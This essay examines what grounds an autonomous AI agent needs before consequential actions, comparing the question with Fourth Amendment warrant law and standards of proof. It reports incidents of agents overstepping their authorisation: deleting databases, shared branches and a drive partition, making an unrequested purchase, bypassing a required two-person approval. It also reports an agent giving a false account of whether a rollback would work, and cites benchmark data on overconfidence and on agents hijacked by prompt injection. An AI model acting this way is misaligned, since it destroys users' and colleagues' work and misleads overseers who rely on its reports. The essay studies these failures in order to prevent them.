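# What justification should an autonomous agent need before acting?

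## When an agent's action calls for a justification

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answering questions. Companies and private users give agents access to mailboxes, databases, payment cards and program code, and often let them work unsupervised for long stretches. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most of an agent's actions are harmless and easy to reverse, but some are neither, and for those the agent's justification matters. An action's justification is the grounds available beforehand for believing that the action is permissible and right.

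US law on search warrants has long dealt with a similar problem. A police officer also acts for someone else, with powers that can do damage, and the law sets out what the officer must show before using them. "Principal" is also a legal term. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, in which the agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The restatement also requires the agent's consent, which an AI system cannot give in the legal sense, so the legal terms fit the principal's role better than the agent's.

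### From a request to a tool call

The language model at the core of an agent produces only text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a few facts about the computer and the user's message. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

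The user sets the task and the agent works out the steps. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the vendor and the amount, picks an expense category and files the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. The employee never mentioned categories, caps or shared drives. A chatbot without tools could read the receipts but not file the claim.

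Any check on an action before it happens has to run in the short gap after the model requests a tool call and before the harness executes it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built one such check, a program between the agent and its tools that forwards each call, blocks it, or holds it until the user decides.

### Which actions are consequential

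Holding every tool call until it is justified would make agents useless, and most calls don't need it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's customer traffic and used its model Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are rough because Claude judged each call in isolation and the traffic came from a single provider over a few months. The 0.8% is also a share of individual calls, and one job can contain many. If irreversible calls were evenly spread, an agent that made 250 calls would take two irreversible actions.

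An action is consequential if it is hard to undo, affects people other than the principal, or goes beyond what the principal plainly asked for.

| Action | Hard to undo? | Affects others? | Beyond the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | No, unless the contents are private | Only if the file concerns them | If the file lies outside the task |
| Editing a draft | No, where the software keeps old versions | Not while the draft is private | If the edit changes more than the user asked |
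| Wiring money | Usually | Yes | Depends on who chose the payee and the amount |
| Deleting shared data | Depends on backups | Yes | Unless the request identified the data |

Reading is usually safe, but Yan classifies the sensitivity of the data separately from the type of action because opening a bank record is technically a read and still exposes something private. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test runs, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. The agent altered nothing, but it went well beyond the request by searching the home directory outside that workspace and opening a private finance file.

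Whether anyone can undo an action depends less on the command than on circumstances such as whether a backup exists. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude deleted a year of William Baude's constitutional law lecture notes while renumbering pages for him. The notes survived because there was a copy in Dropbox. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a worse case, in which Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. Before deleting anything, an agent therefore needs grounds to believe, among other things, that a backup exists.

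The third test covers actions that cost little. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Wang and colleagues class this as a boundary violation, meaning the agent did more than the user understood he had delegated. They found such violations in 261 of their 695 incidents, but they studied only publicly reported failures, so the proportion does not measure how often agents do this in ordinary use.

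Meeting one of the tests doesn't make an action wrong. A wire transfer is consequential even when the principal has specified it to the last cent, because the money is hard to get back, so it needs better grounds than a spelling correction does.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

An authorisation is permission for an action from someone entitled to give it, which is different from technical access. Wang and colleagues describe a bug fix at Amazon in which the company's Kiro agent used an engineer's elevated access to make a production change without the required approval from two people. The system allowed the change although nobody had agreed to it, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours.

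Authorisation is also distinct from justification, and people tend to confuse both with the account an agent gives afterwards and with a good outcome, though each of the four can occur without the others.

An agent can exceed its authorisation even when the outcome is good. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages she could clear from her work inbox. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived some threads and deleted a few emails without asking. The deleted emails were all promotions, so Emily lost nothing of value, but she had asked only for suggestions and the agent had no reason to think she wanted more. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their benchmark, where they ran 286 tasks with four models in several configurations, for 6,864 runs in all. The agents completed the task in 6,327 runs, and in 1,209 of those (19.1%)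 they also did something outside their authorisation, which a user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed.

An agent can also give a good explanation of an action it had no justification for. In spring 2026 the coding agent Cursor deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent said afterwards that it had relied on a guess, that nobody had given it permission, and that it had run a command it did not understand. This is hard to fault as an explanation, but it amounts to saying that the agent had no justification. The hosting company later restored the data, but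 that did not make the original decision any better. Explanations can also be false. After Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, it told him that a rollback would not work, and Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data himself.

An action can be authorised without being justified. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster. The agent picked the job whose name looked most similar and tried to delete it. Suppose the job was in fact the user's. The user's permission would have covered the deletion, but the agent would still have lacked a justification, because it had only a resemblance between names to go on and would have done the same if the job had been a colleague's. If the job also held a week of unsaved results, deleting it would have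 had a bad outcome as well.

Justification without authorisation is rarer. It takes something like a forged approval that no reasonable check would have exposed. An agent that relied on one would have had sound grounds for believing it had permission, even though it did not.

Whoever decides whether an action should go ahead does not yet know its outcome and cannot rely on a later explanation. The decision therefore has to rest on permission and grounds for acting. The agent also needs grounds for believing that it has permission and that the permission covers the action.

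### "Clean up old branches"

An incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log involves most of these difficulties. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, which stores a program's source files and their history. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the ones it took to be old, and issued a command to delete them.

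The first and last steps look similar as tool calls because each is a short line of text that the harness passes on for execution. The listing changes nothing, but the deletion is consequential on every test. It removes the branch names that point to the work on the server, so the team can recover the work only if someone still has a copy. The branches may belong to colleagues who never spoke to the agent. Anthropic points out that the user may have meant only the local branches.

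The agent lacked a good reason to believe that these particular branches, on this server, were the ones the user wanted deleted and was entitled to delete, although it knew the user wanted old branches deleted and their names and dates gave some indication of age. It could have given a fluent explanation afterwards, and quite possibly nobody would have missed the branches, but neither would have justified the deletion.

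### Why an agent oversteps

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could explain the branch deletion. The first is too much initiative. The agent understands the goal but pursues it further than the user would approve, deleting whatever seems to be in the way. This is hard to train out because people want agents to take some initiative. In an account of its Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave) that predates the October 2026 revision, OpenAI expected models to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The second reason is an honest mistake, such as taking a shared branch for the user's own or a live system for a test copy. The third is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a file, web page or email that the agent will read, and the agent follows it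 as though it came from the user. The fourth is that the model might pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for this behavior.

People who deploy agents also make mistakes. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists overbroad mandates, such as "resolve all complaints", and loops that retry a failed action without limit. An operator who gives an agent deletion rights on the shared server and tells it to keep the repository tidy helps cause any harmful deletion that follows.

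Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. Agents went outside their authorisation in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a shortcut that was easier than the proper route, and in 17.6% under malicious planted instructions. Having the models reason at greater length made almost no difference over the whole benchmark (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). The absolute rates should be read with some caution because each task contains a known temptation and leaves the forbidden path open. They don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overstep. The comparison between the two kinds of pressure is more reliable, and it suggests that protecting agents against attackers would leave much of the problem in place.

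An overeager agent, a mistaken one and a hijacked one can all issue the same delete command, and someone watching the tool calls can't easily tell which cause is behind it. A requirement that applied only after someone had diagnosed the cause would come too late to stop the action. This is a reason to ask about the grounds for the action rather than the agent's motives.

### Three questions, and the warrant clause

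For any consequential action, one can ask how strong the grounds are, how specific the permission is, and who else has checked. In the branch deletion, the agent relied on a pattern match and a four-word permission, and nobody had checked.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution addresses the first two questions for officers seeking a warrant. The generation that ratified it in 1791 had lived with general warrants, which named no specific person, place or thing and left the choice to the officer. The amendment allows a warrant only "upon probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and only one "particularly describing the place to be searched, and the persons or things to be ...". Probable cause is a standard of proof that sets how strong the grounds must be before the search may begin. In modern law it means a fair probability, judged on the facts of the case. The requirement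 for a particular description, which lawyers call particularity, sets how specific the permission must be. The oath also makes officers personally answerable for the truth of the facts in their applications, which they normally swear to in a written statement called an affidavit.

The parallel is imperfect because a warrant protects citizens against the state, whereas the person who loses files to an agent is often the one who gave it the task and could have consented to the loss. The parallel fits better when the agent reaches other people's work, as it did on the shared server.

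The clause does not specify who must decide; that rule comes from case law. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the Supreme Court that the inferences from the evidence belong to "a neutral and detached magistrate", not to an officer "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". His concern was that even someone who reasons well is poorly placed to judge whether the evidence for the next step is good enough when they are intent on finishing a job. The agent that deleted the branches was in a similar position, since it was in the middle of cleaning them up.

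## General warrants and why they were condemned

When British ministers of the eighteenth century issued general warrants, they left their officers to choose whom to arrest or where to search, much as the agent that set out to "clean up old branches" had to choose the branches itself. Davies (1999), in *Recovering the Original Fourth Amendment*, gives as typical examples orders to arrest "suspected persons" or search "suspicious places". People also used the term for warrants issued without adequate grounds. The two faults often occurred together, since an official who named no suspect often had no idea who the suspect was. An officer with such a warrant could enter whichever houses he chose, break open the furniture and carry off what he found.

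### The North Briton cases

Ministers had issued hundreds of these warrants since the restoration of the monarchy in 1660, according to vLex's *Wilkes Cases*. The one that provoked the dispute dates from April 1763. *The North Briton*, an opposition paper written mainly by the member of Parliament John Wilkes, had attacked a speech by the King in its issue No. 45. Lord Halifax, a Secretary of State, treated the issue as a seditious libel, a criminal attack in print on the government. He ordered four royal messengers, the ministers' arresting officers, to find and arrest its authors, printers and publishers and seize their papers. The warrant named none of the people to be arrested. The messengers arrested more than forty men, by Davies's count.

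The law report of Wilkes's later suit, BAILII's *Wilkes v Wood*, describes the arrest and search. Halifax issued the warrant on 26 April, received his first information about the author on 29 April, and had Wilkes arrested on 30 April. He admitted in court that the warrant went unused for three days while his men looked for evidence. At Wilkes's house a smith opened four locked drawers, and the messengers put the papers and a pocket-book into a sack without making an inventory. Partway through, another messenger arrived with new orders from Halifax to take all manuscripts. When Wilkes's friends asked a messenger on what authority he was keeping them out, he could cite only a verbal order from Robert Wood, the secretary of another minister.

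The printers sued the messengers for trespass. The plaintiff in *Huckle v. Money* (University of Chicago Press) was a journeyman employed by a printer. The messengers had held him for about six hours and treated him well. Chief Justice Charles Pratt thought £20 might have covered the personal injury, but he let a larger award stand because the jury had seen a minister claim arbitrary power over all the King's subjects. After two full trials, the other plaintiffs received £200 each by consent.

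Wilkes sued Wood, who had supervised the search, for £5,000. The government's lawyer answered that officials had issued such warrants for generations without challenge. Pratt's charge to the jury, reproduced in University of Chicago Press' *Wilkes v. Wood*, emphasized that the warrant named no offenders, that no inventory was made, and that the messengers were free "to search wherever their suspicions may chance to fall". He added that damages could punish and deter as well as compensate. After about half an hour, the jury awarded Wilkes £1,000. In 1769 he won a further £4,000 from Halifax himself.

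In 1765 a higher court reviewed another of the printers' cases, *Money v. Leach* (University of Chicago Press). Lord Mansfield held that a magistrate, not the officer, should weigh the information against a suspect: "The magistrate ought to judge; and should give certain directions to the officer." He gave little weight to the argument that such warrants had long been used, because only one office had used them. He suspected that its clerks had kept copying a form of warrant after the statute it was based on had expired.

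### Entick v Carrington

John Entick's case is the most famous of the series, although Halifax's warrant named him and so was not general in the usual sense. In November 1762 messengers led by Nathan Carrington broke into his house, searched it for four hours and took papers, looking for evidence that he wrote for another opposition weekly, *The Monitor*. He sued only after the North Briton plaintiffs had begun to win. The jury decided the facts, left the law to the judges and set damages at £300 in case they ruled for him. The London Review of Books' *Entick v. Carrington* recounts that the jury treated the messengers' reading of his papers as part of the wrong.

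Pratt, by then Lord Camden, gave the court's judgment in 1765. He began from the rule that anyone who enters another person's property commits a trespass unless he can point to a law that allows the entry. The messengers therefore had to produce a statute or a common-law rule that let a Secretary of State order the seizure of a suspected libeller's papers, and they could produce neither. The government argued that printers had long submitted to these warrants, that no court had ever declared them illegal, and that the power was essential for suppressing sedition. Camden rejected these arguments because neither long use nor the needs of the state could create a legal power.

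He also compared the seizure with a search for stolen goods, which the common law did allow. For that search, the owner of the goods had to swear that they had been stolen and show strong reason to believe they were in a particular place, and he was liable for trespass if the search found nothing.

Lawyers still quote Camden's remark that if a power is law, "it will be found in our books", but he may never have said it. Two manuscript reports, one of them held by Lincoln's Inn, a London lawyers' society, are closer in date to the judgment than the standard text of 1781, and neither contains the line. The court's decision does not depend on the remark.

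Endicott's *Was Entick v Carrington a Landmark?* concludes that generality was not the real problem in these cases. Entick's warrant specified whose papers to take, though it was vague about which ones, and it failed because Halifax had no power to grant it. An instruction to an agent can fail for the same reason. A user may name the exact branch to delete on the shared server, but if the branch belongs to a colleague and the user has no right to delete it, the agent has no authorisation.

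### Writs of assistance

American colonists had a similar grievance against writs of assistance, court orders that told officials and ordinary subjects to help a customs officer search for smuggled goods. According to the *Editorial Note* in the Legal Papers of John Adams, the holder of a writ could enter any house by day, accompanied by a constable, without applying to a court for that particular search. The writ remained valid until six months after the death of the king in whose name the court had issued it. *Thomas Hutchinson's Draft of a Writ of Assistance* (1761), from Boston, commands all justices, sheriffs, constables and "all other our Officers and Subjects" to let the customs officer Charles Paxton search wherever he suspects smuggled goods, and to help him.

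George II died in October 1760, so the officers in Massachusetts needed new writs. Boston merchants opposed them, and in February 1761 the lawyer James Otis argued the merchants' case. He accepted special writs, which were granted to particular officers for particular houses after someone swore to a suspicion. But he attacked the general writ on several grounds, which Adams's *Abstract of the Argument* records. It commanded everyone in the king's dominions. It had no practical end, and the holder never had to return it to the court with an account of what he had done. It let him, his deputies and even their servants enter any house on bare suspicion.

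Otis also cited an officer named Pew, who had signed his writ over to his successor, Ware, so no judge ever considered whether Ware should have one. When a justice of the peace summoned Ware for swearing or breaking the Sabbath, Ware heard him out and then searched the justice's house from garret to cellar.

Jeremiah Gridley, arguing for the customs officers, relied on acts of Parliament and English practice. He added that taxes paid for the fleets and armies that protected everyone, and that Massachusetts already let tax collectors seize goods and jail debtors without a trial.

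Adams, then a young lawyer in the audience, wrote up Otis's speech afterwards from rough notes, and his editors think he embellished its style but kept the legal points. Otis seems to have exaggerated when he claimed that nobody could call a writ-holder to account. In England, a customs officer who searched and found nothing had to pay damages, and senior officers normally demanded good information before they let anyone use the writ. Otis's colleague Oxenbridge Thacher argued more narrowly, and more convincingly, that English customs officers answered to the court that issued their writs, while the Massachusetts court had no such control over officers in Boston. The colony had copied only the text of the English writ, which did not include much of what made it tolerable in England.

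The judges ruled against Otis and in favour of the writs that November, after they inquired into English practice and learned that a clerk made out general writs whenever the customs commissioners asked. The Massachusetts legislature cut the judges' pay and passed a bill to limit the writs to specific searches, which the governor vetoed. Parliament reaffirmed the writs for all the colonies in 1767, but most colonial judges then avoided issuing them in general form.

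### From the declarations to the Fourth Amendment

Virginia's Declaration of Rights of 1776 condemned general warrants by name. The term covered warrants to search suspected places without evidence of a crime and warrants to seize unnamed people. The Massachusetts declaration of 1780, which Adams largely drafted, required a warrant to have a cause supported by oath and a "special designation of the persons or objects of search, arrest, or seizure". It also introduced the phrase "unreasonable searches and seizures", which the Fourth Amendment combined with similar conditions for a warrant.

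It is uncertain how much each case contributed to the Fourth Amendment. In 1886 the US Supreme Court said the amendment's framers had the propositions in Entick's case in mind. Davies doubts this, because the long version of Camden's judgment appeared only in 1781, after Massachusetts had adopted most of the wording. By contrast, Americans had read about the Wilkes trials in their newspapers at the time.

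Historians also disagree about what the founders feared. Davies argues that they wanted to stop legislatures from authorising general warrants and regarded specific warrants as a protection. He reads "unreasonable" as their label for a search under a general warrant, not as a standard for searches without any warrant. William Cuddihy reads the amendment more broadly, as a guard against other kinds of abusive law enforcement too, and argues that some states went on using and accepting general warrants until the mid-1780s. Davies replies that some of this evidence comes from wartime emergencies. Some also comes from customs laws that allowed a search of "any house", but Virginia's required sworn information first, so the phrase more plausibly meant any building of that kind than any house an officer chose. He concedes that Southern slave patrol laws ignored these protections, but denies that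 they show how the founders regarded a free man's house.

Donohue (2016), in *The Original Fourth Amendment*, goes further than Davies, arguing that the text barred the government from entering a home or business against the owner's wishes without a specific warrant, except in pursuit of a known felon. Her main opponent, Akhil Amar, reads the amendment as requiring only that searches be reasonable. He thinks the founders distrusted warrants themselves, partly because a warrant could shield an officer from a lawsuit. The record contains little evidence that they distrusted warrants as such. Otis accepted special writs in the same speech in which he attacked general ones, and Massachusetts told its officials how to write a valid warrant.

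Davies and Donohue agree that officers in 1789 could seldom enter a house without a warrant. Davies thinks the ordinary law of trespass already restrained officers, so the founders could control them by controlling warrants. That stopped working in the nineteenth century, when legislatures and courts gave officers broad powers of their own. An agent that already has the passwords to a company's servers is closer to these later officers. Rules about what a permission must contain will not restrain the agent if the system lets it act without one. Amazon's Kiro, for example, changed a live service without the required approvals.

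### Six objections and what each would demand of an agent

The critics of general warrants had at least six complaints, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

Halifax had no stated cause when he issued his warrant, and the information that arrived three days later could not have influenced his decision. Pratt told the Wilkes jury that proof of a later republication could not justify a warrant issued several weeks earlier. By the same reasoning, an agent should have its grounds before it acts and record them then, because an account written afterwards can draw on facts the agent learned only by acting. The objection that a warrant lacked a stated cause does not settle how strong the grounds must be. An agent that records "these branch names look old" has stated a cause, though a weak one.

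A warrant that names no target calls for a different remedy, which is to identify the things affected before touching them. The agent deleting branches could have shown the user a list of them instead of passing a pattern to the delete command. This requirement doesn't limit the size of a job, since a list of two hundred branches can be as specific as a list of two. It also does little to prevent mistakes about ownership, as in Entick's case, where the warrant named him and the search was still unlawful.

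The complaint about discretion was partly social. Otis was indignant that "menial servants" could search a gentleman's house, and colonists expected standing and sound judgment of a justice of the peace but not of a constable. An agent may well judge the age of a branch better than its user does, so an objection based on poor judgment becomes weaker as models improve. But skill does not give an agent the right to decide whose work to put at risk. That choice should stay with the principal or the owner of the work, and an agent should not be able to pass its permission to a second agent as Pew passed his writ to Ware. An agent does need freedom to choose its methods if it is to be useful, just as a messenger with a specific warrant still had to decide which drawer to open first.

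Mansfield's demand for a magistrate supports having someone other than the agent check a consequential action before the agent takes it. The check should review the action itself, because it could easily become a formality. Courts issued the writs of assistance, but no judge examined the grounds for any particular search, and in England the clerk did not even require a sworn statement. A user's general approval at the start of a session is therefore not enough. Mansfield's objection gives no reason to review harmless steps, and it does not settle whether the reviewer has to be a person.

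The allow rule, a saved setting that approves a whole class of actions in advance, is a close modern counterpart to permissions that never end. A user may create one for an afternoon's work and forget it, much as Halifax's office seems to have kept using a form after its statute had lapsed. A permission for consequential actions should expire with the task that called for it. A standing permission to read one project's files does much less harm, and the objections to the writs don't apply to it. An end date is not enough by itself, since Halifax's messengers needed only four days to reach Wilkes's study. Otis's related point, that the holder never had to report back, supports keeping a record of what the agent did. A record can't prevent damage, but it helps people repair it. Wilkes could not prove which papers he had lost because nobody had listed them.

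The last complaint was that officials claimed legal protection for anyone who carried out a general warrant. Wood and the messengers pleaded Halifax's order as their defence, but the juries made them pay anyway. An agent has no money and no court can make it pay, so this objection applies to the people and companies that deploy it. They should not escape responsibility by pointing to a broad permission that someone once clicked to approve. The objection does not support any particular check before the agent acts, nor does it make deployers liable for every mistake. At common law, an officer who carried out a valid, specific warrant was safe even if he found nothing, and the person whose sworn complaint had led to the search had to pay instead.

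## How strong the grounds must be

An old-looking name is a weak reason for an agent to delete a branch. A standard of proof sets how strong a reason must be, and US law has several. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026), the government needs more proof for steps that intrude more severely on someone's liberty.

### From a hunch to proof beyond reasonable doubt

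A hunch does not justify any intrusion. In one case, an officer at an airport saw two people with similar bags who stood apart in a queue and kept glancing at each other. He guessed that they were hiding that they were travelling together, stopped them and found cocaine. The Supreme Court held that his grounds for the stop were too weak, and finding the cocaine did not change this.

Reasonable suspicion permits a brief stop and, where the officer has reason to fear a weapon, a pat-down of the outer clothing. The standard comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule* reprints. Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, suspected two men of planning a robbery after watching them take turns walking past a shop window and peering in, five or six times each. When he asked the men and a companion for their names, they mumbled something, so he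 patted them down and found revolvers on two of them. McFadden did not have probable cause for an arrest, but the Court upheld the search because he could point to "specific and articulable facts" and looked only for weapons, reaching inside the men's clothing only after he had felt a gun. The Court called a frisk a serious intrusion but a smaller one than an arrest, and weighed the intrusion against the risk that the men would shoot him.

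Probable cause permits an arrest or a search warrant. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court set the test as a "fair probability" and told magistrates to weigh everything in the affidavit together. A fair probability can be less than an even chance. The Court later held that an officer who found cocaine in a car with three people in it had probable cause to arrest all three, although no evidence singled out any one of them. A search or an arrest is serious for the person concerned, but it comes early in an investigation, and police who needed trial-level proof before searching could rarely collect any.

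Preponderance of the evidence means that a claim is more likely true than not. It is the standard of proof in most civil suits, where one private party usually wants money from another and a mistake in favour of either is about equally bad.

Clear and convincing evidence is a standard between the usual civil one, a preponderance of the evidence, and the criminal one, proof beyond reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) explains why an intermediate standard can be useful. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was ill but denied that he was dangerous. The Court thought a preponderance too weak, because he stood to lose far more from a mistake than the state did and should not have to share the risk equally. But it also declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because psychiatrists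 can seldom be that certain, a sick person who is wrongly released suffers too, and doctors and relatives who keep seeing a patient have chances to correct a wrongful commitment.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) extended this standard to juvenile courts in the case of a twelve-year-old boy accused of stealing $112. The New York judge acknowledged that the evidence might not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence. The boy faced up to six years in an institution. The Court reversed because he, like an adult defendant, stood to lose his liberty and good name. The standard does not require certainty, because a court that did could never convict anyone.

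An agent's steps also differ in how much disruption they cause. Branch names that look old are something like reasonable suspicion. They give the agent good reason to look up who last worked on each branch, which harms nobody, but not to delete any. McFadden's pat-down was likewise a limited step that let him find out whether a larger one was necessary.

### What judges take the words to mean

For *Burdens of Proof* (1982), McCauliff sent every federal judge a questionnaire asking what percentage of certainty each standard requires. Between 164 and 175 judges gave a figure for each of the standards below. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports how 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, answered similar questions at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

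| Standard | A step it permits | McCauliff, average | *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Stop and frisk | 29.6% | 42.1% (22.5) |
| Probable cause | Arrest, search warrant | 44.5% | 49.7% (16.6) |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Civil judgment | 55.3% | 54.4% (5.4) |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Commitment to a mental hospital | 75.0% | 73.4% (10.6) |
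| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90.3% | 90.1% (7.0) |

The averages are in the expected order, but individual judges differ widely. In McCauliff's survey, two judges put probable cause at 10% and one put it at 90%. Twenty-one thought that proof beyond reasonable doubt meant 100%. In the later survey, answers varied most for reasonable suspicion and probable cause. Judges apply those two standards without a jury, so whether a search is lawful may depend on which judge hears the case. Many judges also seem to treat probable cause as an even chance, although the law sets it lower. *Judge Boggs and Probable Cause* reports that Judge Danny Boggs suggested a figure much lower still, 5 to 10%. Neither survey used a random sample, and judges may decide real cases differently from how they answer a survey.

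Courts have nevertheless refused to set numerical thresholds. The Supreme Court doubted in *Gates* that a precise figure would help, and in 2003 it called probable cause incapable of "quantification into percentages". Judges who wrote to McCauliff objected that proof is a matter of quality, that they don't think in percentages and that the same words mean different things in different kinds of case. When a number does enter a case, courts can give it more weight than it deserves. The appeals court of the District of Columbia overturned a robbery finding against a juvenile because the only eyewitness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten, which was lower than surveyed judges wanted. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

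Kerr (2011) makes a better argument for vagueness in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause*. An affidavit lists the police work that produced evidence, but it usually omits the work that produced nothing and always omits what the police never tried. Kerr argues that a judge looking for a "fair probability" can allow for these gaps by instinct, but a judge who had to find a 45% probability would calculate from the figures in the affidavit, especially where the evidence is only statistical. An agent's estimate can have the same gap. If an agent reports 97% confidence after reading only the branch names, its estimate doesn't account for the ownership records it never opened.

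The legal scholar Erica Goldberg takes the opposite view of tools such as drug-sniffing dogs, face recognition and DNA matching. She argues that people can measure how often these tools are wrong, but judges cannot tell which error rates are too high as long as the standard stays vague. An agent is more like these tools than like a human detective, because its developer can run it thousands of times and count the mistakes. Kerr's argument is a good reason to distrust a number that an agent makes up on the spot, but not to avoid numbers when deciding how cautious agents should be in general.

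### A threshold from the costs of error

In his separate opinion in *Winship*, Justice John Marshall Harlan argued that the standard of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. He reasoned that a court can only believe that something probably happened, so it will sometimes be wrong, and that a higher standard lets more guilty people go but convicts fewer innocent ones. He cited an article on decision theory, which expresses this reasoning as a calculation.

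Let p be the probability, on the evidence the agent has, that an action is permissible and right. If it is, acting gains B (the benefit). If it isn't, acting costs H (the harm). Refraining gains and costs nothing. The expected value of acting, meaning the average result over many such cases, is

pB − (1 − p)H.

Acting is better than refraining when this is above zero, that is, when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Rearranged, the condition is

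p > H / (H + B).

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.5, the civil standard. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* notes that theorists have taken his ratio to mean about 90% certainty. The formula also gives the ratio of harm to benefit that a threshold implies. McCauliff's average of 75% for clear and convincing evidence implies that a mistaken finding is three times as bad as a missed one. Her average of 44.5% for probable cause implies that a groundless search is only about four fifths as bad as a missed chance to find evidence. The judges did not calculate these ratios, and some might reject the one for searches if they saw it.

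For the branches on the shared server, suppose that a correct deletion is worth 1, since it only makes a list tidier, and that deleting a colleague's unsaved work is worth -200. The threshold is then 200/201, or about 0.995. If an agent can only delete the branches or leave them alone, it should leave them alone when it is 95% sure.

The agent can usually also ask. Suppose a reviewer who never makes a mistake can check the deletion, and the interruption and delay lose the agent c = 0.5. If the deletion is right, the reviewer approves it and the agent gains B − c. If it is wrong, the reviewer stops it and the agent loses only c. The expected value of asking is pB − c.

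Asking is better than refraining when pB − c > 0, which means p > c/B = 0.5. Asking is better than acting alone when the expected harm from acting, (1 − p)H, exceeds c, which means p < 1 − c/H = 0.9975. The agent should therefore refrain when p is below 0.5, ask when p is between 0.5 and 0.9975, and act alone when p is above 0.9975.

| Probability that the deletion is right | Act alone | Ask | Refrain | Best choice |
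|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −139.7 | −0.2 | 0 | Refrain |
| 0.9 | −19.1 | 0.4 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.996 | 0.196 | 0.496 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.999 | 0.799 | 0.499 | 0 | Act alone |

At 0.996 confidence, the agent is sure enough to act if nobody is available, but it does better to ask if somebody is. Having the option to ask raises the confidence the agent needs to act alone. It also lets the agent pursue many deletions it would otherwise have to give up, including all those with confidence between 0.5 and 0.995.

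The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a tidy list of branches is worth. Real reviewers also make mistakes, and the more they make, the less valuable asking becomes. The direction in which the thresholds move is more informative than their values. If the agent first saves a copy of every branch, the harm from a wrong deletion falls from 200 to 4, and the agent may act alone once it is 87.5% sure. In *Addington* the Court accepted a lower standard partly because others could correct a mistake later, and a backup likewise makes an agent's mistake correctable. Making a backup is often much easier than raising the agent's certainty from 90% to 99.75%.

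### Whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy

The obvious source of a value for p in the formula is the agent's own estimate. This works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the actions it gives a 90% chance of being right turn out to be right.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks with three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model then estimated the probability that the work was correct. The second agent could read the code but could not run it. The estimates were far too high for all three models.

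| Model | Average estimate after the work | Tasks actually solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before work began. Kaddour and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues, which found that every model it tested on coding tasks was overconfident.

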